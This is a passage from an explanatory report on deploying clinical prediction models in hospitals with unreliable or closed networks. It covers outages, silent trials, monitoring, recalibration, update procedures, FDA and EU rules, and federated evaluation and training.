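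A clinic that sometimes has a connection can run its model on site and synchronise its data when the connection returns. In the Nigerian camps, which came close to this design, the laptop scored each X-ray immediately and the study's coordinators could view the images remotely. A lost connection would delay the coordinators' access to the images but not the patient's result.

SPIRA, a project at the University of São Paulo in Brazil, stores data locally but runs its model elsewhere. The model analyzes a patient's speech for signs of respiratory insufficiency, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide. *Making a Pipeline Production-Ready* (Lawand, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system handles unreliable hospital internet.

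The app saves each recording on the device before trying to send it. When a connection returns, the app may send many recordings at once. A receiving program checks the data with the app before storing it, then places a request in a queue. A separate service with a GPU works through the queue and returns the results the same way. The other parts can run on cheaper computers. A burst of recordings makes the queue longer but doesn't overload the model.

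If 60 recordings arrive together and each takes five seconds to process, the last result is ready after five minutes. That wait is short compared with the hours a recording may have spent on the device. A patient who was breathing adequately in the morning may be in danger by the time the result arrives, so each result should show when the recording was made. The design protects the data, but it can't support urgent decisions while the connection is down. Lawand and colleagues describe the architecture but give no results from hospital use.

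When a cloud service has a local fallback, the hospital's software sends a request to the cloud model and waits for a set time, say ten seconds. If no answer arrives, it runs a smaller model on site. The hospital needs a separate alert threshold for each model, and the screen should show which model produced the score.

The smaller version of Philadelphia's P-WIN would be a reasonable fallback, since it needs only 12 variables and caught nearly as many emergencies as the full model. But even a small local model is useless if the outage has taken down the patient records or the computer it runs on.

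### What outages have done to hospitals

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each computer by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. The team had already been scanning the hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect cyberattacks.

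The failures affected 1,098 separate services. At least 239 of these dealt directly with patient care, including access to records, scans and fetal monitors. Most affected hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48 hours.

At 52 organisations, which run 299 hospitals, the FHIR interface to the patient record also stopped responding during the outage, for a median of 5.1 hours. A model that relied on this interface would have received no new data, even if its own server was working. An isolated server would not have received the faulty update automatically, but its model would still have been of little use if the record system and the doctors' PCs were down.

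Tully and colleagues inferred all this from outside the hospitals. They couldn't tell whether staff had worked around a problem, and they didn't measure harm to patients.

The evidence of harm is stronger for ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studied attacks on American hospitals using claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that patient numbers fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. If 3% of such patients would normally die, that is about one extra death per 100 patients.

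In an earlier version of the study, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay reached such estimates by comparing 163 hospitals affected by 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021 with others in the same state but outside the local market. This comparison makes it fairly likely that the attacks caused the extra deaths. However, the study can't separate the effect of losing records from that of losing scans or laboratory results, and it doesn't estimate the effect of losing a prediction model.

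Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths there. The extra work can still be considerable. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) cites a 15% rise in emergency visits at neighbouring facilities after an attack on four others.

The effect was smaller in England during the WannaCry attack of 2017. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019).

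A hospital can also lose a cloud model when all its own systems are working. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This does not show that any hospital lost a clinical tool, but a hospital that relied on one of those models would have needed a substitute for 19 days. Preferably, it would have tested the substitute beforehand, because instructions and thresholds that suit one model may not suit another.

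| Event | How long it lasted | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update | Usually hours, sometimes over two days | Unaffected computers, standalone devices, paper |
| Ransomware attack | More than 24 days on average | Standalone devices, paper |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days | Local models, other cloud models |

The ransomware figure, from *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, is how long hospitals had to use their downtime procedures. A fallback that staff can manage for an afternoon may not be workable for three weeks.

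### How should a model fail?

Staff need to see when a model has stopped. If a ward's alert list is empty, either no patient is at high risk or the model hasn't run since midnight, and a nurse can't tell which. The screen should therefore show the time of the last successful run, and replace the list with a warning if the model misses two scheduled runs.

A model can also fail without anyone noticing while its computer works normally. In the Australian study, human graders found the photographs of 33 patients unusable, but the software reported the problem for only four of them. It referred another 22, which was harmless because a patient without a usable image should see a specialist anyway, but it cleared the other seven. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports an even weaker quality check in India, where the software recognised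 only 8% of the images that graders considered unusable.

Stricter checks can cause needless rejections, each of which can mean another specialist appointment. The review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* includes a study in which the software rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist only 16%. A clinic can at least count needless rejections, but it would not know about patients whom the software had wrongly cleared.

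During a short outage, the last score can stay on the screen if it is clearly labelled with its date and time and a notice that it is no longer updating. How long it stays should depend on the task. A patient's two-year risk of admission could reasonably stay up throughout a five-hour outage, but a score meant to detect sudden deterioration should not.

When an outage makes the model unavailable, staff need a manual procedure. On a ward, they can go back to scoring patients by hand with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which requires printed charts and a named person to collect the scores. If the phones run over the same network, staff also need another way to call the rapid response team.

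A manual method may need far more supplies than the model did. In the Nigerian camps, 447 people had an X-ray score of 0.5 or more, while 3,083 reported at least one symptom of tuberculosis. If the laptop failed and staff tested everyone with symptoms instead, they could need about seven times as many sputum tests. John and colleagues reported only about twice as many, because they counted the tests done, and fewer than a third of the people with symptoms gave a sample.

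Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared for downtime, and that working without the usual systems raises the risk of medical error. A hospital could rehearse by switching off the model's display on one ward for a shift, while a second team still watches the scores, and timing how long staff take to notice and change over. The rehearsal would reveal problems such as paper charts locked in an office or new nurses who have never calculated NEWS by hand.

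The rehearsal should include the restart of the record system, when nurses may spend hours typing in measurements from paper. If the model treats these as new, it could issue a burst of alerts about problems that staff have already dealt with, or show a reassuring score based on a blood pressure from the previous night. Staff should keep using the paper scores until each patient has a fresh set of vital signs in the record.

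## How can a model be validated, monitored and updated inside a closed network?

When a model runs in its developer's cloud, the developer can see failed requests and strange inputs, and can correct the model for every customer at once. In a closed network, the developer sees errors only if the hospital reports them. Only the hospital can check whether the predictions were right, because it knows what happened to its patients afterwards. Its staff also have to carry in each new version and test it.

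Few hospitals have published how they validate, monitor and update models inside a closed network. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases and found 18 studies of clinical AI after development. Only some of those studies monitored a model in live use, mostly in radiology.

A cautious hospital tests a model on its own past records, then runs it silently on live data before releasing it. After release, the hospital monitors the model, recalibrates it when its probabilities drift, and replaces it when recalibration no longer helps.

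### Testing on past records

The hospital first tests the model on patients whose outcomes it already knows. Staff give the model only what was in the record at the time of the prediction, then compare its predictions with what happened. Results from another hospital cannot replace this test. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* tested models for suspected appendicitis in children at a second hospital. The models performed worse there, partly because a different share of the children had appendicitis.

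The most recent records make the best test set. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) used appointments from 2015 to 2021 to train and test a model that predicts which outpatients in Zurich will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUC was 0.65 on a randomly held-back fifth of those appointments and 0.61 on 13 months of live data. A random split puts old and new appointments in both parts, so it can't show how well a model performs on later data. Holding back the final year would have been a harder and more realistic test.

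The hospital should run this test with the exact file, software and computer that it will use for patients. If the model has to be compressed to fit, the hospital should validate the compressed version, because compression can worsen performance, as it did on the Finnish cancer records and in intensive-care risk scores, and a test of the original wouldn't show this.

A few hundred of these test cases, saved with the model's answers, make a useful reference set. After any later change, including a security patch, staff can rerun them and see which answers have changed.

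### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, the model scores current patients but clinicians don't see the results. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney to predict which of them will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 on live ones, which is no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

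The main cause of the poor performance was the file format, although the researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the blockage raised the AUC only to 0.51. The training images were JPEGs and the live ones PNGs. JPEG compression alters an image slightly, and the network had apparently come to depend on those alterations. When the team saved the live images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining with the new cases, it was about 0.91 in a second silent trial of 202 children.

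During the failure, the software did not crash and returned a probability for every child. It runs on a local computer and sends nothing over the internet, so an outside supplier would not have noticed the problem.

Most drops are much smaller, and finding the cause takes some work. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) examined a University of Michigan model that predicts which inpatients will catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection common in hospitals. The researchers tested the model on one year of past data, then ran it silently for most of the following year. They later extracted the data for that second period again from the hospital's research database, which receives cleaned-up data days later than the live feed. Comparing the results separates the effect of time from the effect of the live feed.

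| Data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The passage of time alone did not worsen the model's ranking of patients, even though the second year fell during the pandemic. Using the live feed lowered the AUC by 0.016. One weak point was the data on each patient's medication over the previous 90 days, which the feed had to combine from two sources. Replacing these data with the research database's version raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the trial. The feed also failed completely on 10 of 356 days.

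The whole drop from 0.778 to 0.767 could be due to chance, so the study is better evidence for the method than for the size of the effect. A hospital that uses the method can tell whether to call the database team or retrain the model.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It worsened mainly with time. Only 0.7% of patients became infected, so predicting 0.7% for everyone would score 0.007. The model scored 0.189 because its predicted risks were far too high, partly because the researchers used each patient's highest score of the stay. Ötles and colleagues call this calibration fair, which is too generous. The model could rank patients by risk, but its output should not have been read as a probability.

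Hospitals can test language models in the same way. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a three-month silent run in 2025, in which the system checked 884 notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. The system agreed with human reviewers about severity in 62% of notes and about the cause in 87%. Its overall performance was lower than on past notes because documentation and the mix of patients had changed.

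A silent trial needs little hardware. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a chest X-ray model that ran silently on a server CPU during the first wave of COVID-19, taking about two seconds per image. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, kept trial results outside the clinical record so that nobody could act on them by mistake. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, the team also used the silent results to help choose settings and prepare the safety case that the NHS requires.

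The trial has to last until enough patients have had the outcome, and a common rule of thumb is at least 100. Michigan, with over 1,000 beds, had 188 infections in the year, so it would have reached 100 in about six months. A 200-bed hospital with the same infection rate would need between two and three years.

### Monitoring after release

Some checks give an answer the same day, and others have to wait for outcomes.

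| What to check | When the hospital can know | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients scored | Same day | A failed data feed |
| Missing or unusual inputs | Same day | A renamed blood test, a new unit, a new scanner |
| Average score and number of alerts | Within days | A change in the patients or the data |
| Predicted against observed outcomes | Weeks to months | Poor calibration |
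| The same comparison by age, sex or ward | Months to years | Harm to one group that the average hides |

The input check would have helped in Zurich, where the model's most useful predictor was the absence of a recorded reason for the appointment. Appointments without a recorded reason fell from 13–15% of the total in 2015–2019 to 5–6% by 2023, and staff could have seen this drop without waiting to learn which patients failed to attend.

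Checking a model's predictions against outcomes is slow at small sites. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 8% but the true rate has risen to 12%. A site needs about 400 patients to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rise from random variation. Not counting the wait for outcomes, a hospital with 1,000 patients a month reaches that number in less than two weeks, while a clinic with 50 a month takes eight months.

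Outcomes become harder to interpret once staff act on the scores. If 100 patients each have a 20% risk, about 20 will deteriorate without extra treatment. If alerts lead to treatment that prevents ten of those cases, the model will seem to predict twice the true risk. Recalibrating it to these outcomes would lower the scores, so patients would miss the extra treatment and more would deteriorate. Data from the silent trial don't have this problem because staff weren't acting on the scores.

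A control group also avoids this problem. When the Zurich team began phoning patients at high risk of missing their scan, it made no calls for 460 similar appointments. The no-show rate was 22.0% in that group and 21.9% among the 274 patients in the call group, of whom only 158 answered. The scores were therefore no use in practice, which accuracy figures would not have shown. Withholding a reminder call does little harm, but a hospital could hardly withhold sepsis alerts in the same way.

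### Recalibrating a model

If the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, the hospital can correct them without changing the model itself. The usual method adjusts the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

Take the model that predicts 8% on average where 12% of patients have the outcome:

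log-odds of 12% = ln(0.12 / 0.88) = −1.99
log-odds of 8% = ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.44
shift = −1.99 − (−2.44) = 0.45

The hospital adds 0.45 to every patient's log-odds. A patient scored at 20% has log-odds of −1.39, which become −0.94, or a risk of about 28%. A 5% risk becomes 7.6%. The order of the patients and the AUC stay the same, but the number of alerts changes. If the alert threshold is 10%, the model now flags everyone it used to score above 6.6%.

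This calculation is a first approximation because it treats every patient as having the average risk. Suppose the 8% comes from 800 patients at 3% and 200 at 28%. Adding 0.45 to each patient's log-odds raises the average only to 11.3%. Logistic regression can estimate the shift properly from the individual predictions and outcomes, and here it would give about 0.54. It can also estimate a multiplier for the log-odds, in case the model's high scores are too high and its low scores too low.

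The margin of error on the shift is about ±0.2 with 1,000 patients and ±0.6 with 100, so a small clinic could not tell a shift of 0.45 from no shift.

When the outcome rate falls, a hospital has to compare the observed rate with the model's average prediction for the same patients before deciding to recalibrate. In the COVID-19 trial, 10.1% of live examinations preceded a deterioration, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. If the newer patients were less ill, the model may already have given them lower scores, so the drop alone doesn't show that it needs recalibration.

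Recalibration can't repair a model that no longer ranks patients well, like the one in Toronto before the fix. If the AUC has fallen even though the data feed is working, the hospital needs to retrain or replace the model.

### Bringing in a new version

A new version needs nearly as much checking as the original model, because it can perform better on average but worse for some patients. Workum and colleagues warn that a language model's performance can change with each new version. A hospital with an isolated network can at least decide when to install one. A sensible update procedure has six steps.

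1. The developer sends the new model with a digital signature and a list of what has changed.
2. Staff verify the signature on a separate machine before the file enters the network. The developer made the signature with a secret key, and the hospital checks it with a matching public key that it obtained earlier by another route. This works offline.
3. They install the model on a test copy of the live system, with the same kind of processor and the same software.
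4. They run the reference set and look at every case that crosses the alert threshold in either direction.
5. The new version runs silently beside the old one on live patients, and clinicians review a sample of the disagreements.
6. The hospital switches over but keeps the old version ready to restart.

Rolling back an update has to restore more than the model file. A new version usually has its own threshold and recalibration, and combining the old model with the new threshold could be worse than either version. Gupta and colleagues describe free software that packages an imaging model in a container with the programs it needs, which makes it easier to restore everything at once. Staff should rehearse the rollback, because a fault in the model may not become apparent until a weekend.

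Hawkins and colleagues used separate servers for development and live work, and stored the model's name and version with every result. If a version later proves faulty, the hospital can find the patients it affected. A small clinic may not be able to afford a second server, but it can test on the live one at night if nobody needs it then.

### US rules on decision support and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains which software the law excludes from regulation as a device. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must also support a health professional's decision without directing it,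 and let the professional review the reasons for a recommendation so they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options fails the third condition. But FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

| FDA does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
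|---|---|
| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

In FDA's view, a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons. A sepsis or deterioration alert would therefore normally be a device, even if it uses only routine blood tests and vital signs. FDA's guidance isn't binding, but a hospital would be unwise to ignore it. Running the software on the hospital's own server doesn't exempt it either. Federal rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, but that exemption doesn't mention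 hospitals.

A manufacturer that changes a device normally has to decide whether the change needs a new FDA review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how manufacturers can get planned changes to AI devices authorised in advance. The original application includes a plan that lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

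A plan can include changes that differ from site to site, such as recalibration on each hospital's patients, which suits closed networks well. The plan belongs to the manufacturer, so before buying a model, a hospital should ask whether it has such a plan and whether the plan includes local recalibration. Otherwise, the hospital may know that its model is miscalibrated but have no clear permission to correct it.

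The contract should also specify which monitoring data the hospital will send back. An FDA official describes draft advice that manufacturers monitor their AI devices after release, because changes in input data can affect performance in ways that are hard to detect (Guerrieri, 2025, *FDA Perspective*). A manufacturer can't do that for an isolated site unless the hospital exports at least monthly summary data, such as alerts, outcomes and calibration by risk group.

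### The EU's exemption for in-house devices

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device. Most such software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution both makes and uses, on several conditions:

- The institution doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
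- It works under a suitable quality management system, and the device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- It justifies in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets the needs of its patients at the appropriate level of performance.
- It publishes a declaration about the device, keeps technical documentation, reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

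The third condition is the hardest to meet for common tasks. Companies already sell many products for reading chest X-rays, for example. A hospital might argue that these products run only in a cloud it may not use, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the condition, which concerns the patients' needs and not the hospital's network. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing some of the rules for in-house devices.

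### When does a hospital become a provider under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider. A hospital that builds a model for its own use is a provider from the start, because the act counts this as putting the system into service. The heavy duties apply only if the system is high-risk. Medical AI is high-risk when the device rules require a notified body to assess it, so a model under the in-house exemption appears not to be high-risk on that ground. The act lists emergency patient triage separately, so an in-house triage model could still be high-risk.

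A hospital that buys a system is normally a deployer. Article 25 makes it the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a substantial modification to it, or changes the purpose of another system so that that system becomes high-risk. The third condition would apply if Bonn turned its radiology-text service into a diagnostic tool that needed a notified body's approval.

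A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Moving a threshold within the range the provider allows probably isn't substantial. Retraining a bought model on local patients, or compressing it to fit the hospital's computers, could well be, unless the provider planned for it. A hospital should get the provider's written agreement before doing either.

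The deployer of a high-risk system must also monitor it, report serious incidents and keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. In a closed network, these logs may be the only evidence of what the model did.

Most of these duties don't apply yet because a regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, the National Law Review reports. They will apply to separately listed uses such as triage from December 2, 2027. For AI in medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cooley. The device regulation already applies.

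### Learning from other hospitals without pooling records

A hospital with too few patients to test a model can combine its results with those of other hospitals. In federated evaluation, each hospital runs the same model on its own records and shares only totals, such as the number of patients and outcomes at each level of predicted risk. This requires only one exchange, so a hospital with no outside connection can take part by having staff carry out a small file. Very small counts could identify someone, so hospitals usually leave them out.

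Separate results for each site and kind of data are also more informative than a single average. In 2025 Maximilian Zenk and colleagues published an evaluation of brain-tumour models on data held at 32 institutions. The models did well on average but failed on particular kinds of data at some sites.

In federated training, a central server sends a model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it briefly on local records and returns the changes to its parameters. The server averages these changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more patients. For example, if a hospital with 6,000 patients raises one parameter by 0.10 and a hospital with 2,000 lowers it by 0.02, the parameter rises by 0.07 in the shared model. The server then sends out the updated model and the process repeats, often dozens or hundreds of times. Carrying files by hand that many times is impractical, so a closed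 network would need an approved connection to the server.

In 2021 Ittai Dayan and colleagues described a model that 20 institutions around the world had trained this way. It used chest X-rays, vital signs and blood tests to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 symptoms would need. On each site's own test patients, the shared model had an average AUC of 0.920, compared with 0.795 for models trained only at that site. Sites with few patients, or mostly mild cases, gained a great deal. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of federated training, because a small hospital would more likely buy an existing model than train one on its own few cases.

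European hospitals that train a model together also have to decide who its manufacturer is. The in-house exemption doesn't let one hospital make the device and pass it to the others.

The records stay in each hospital, but the parameter changes can reveal something about them. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker who sees these changes can sometimes reconstruct the training images. In a 2023 study of medical images, Ali Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that earlier attacks failed under realistic training conditions, but built one that worked.

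Hospitals can reduce the risk by encrypting their changes to the model so that the server sees only the total, or by adding random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The finished model may also have memorised details of individual patients. The EU's data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so each hospital has to assess the risk before it shares anything. The risk is greatest for a clinic with very few patients, because each patient has more influence on the changes the clinic sends. Such a clinic may do better to join only the evaluation.
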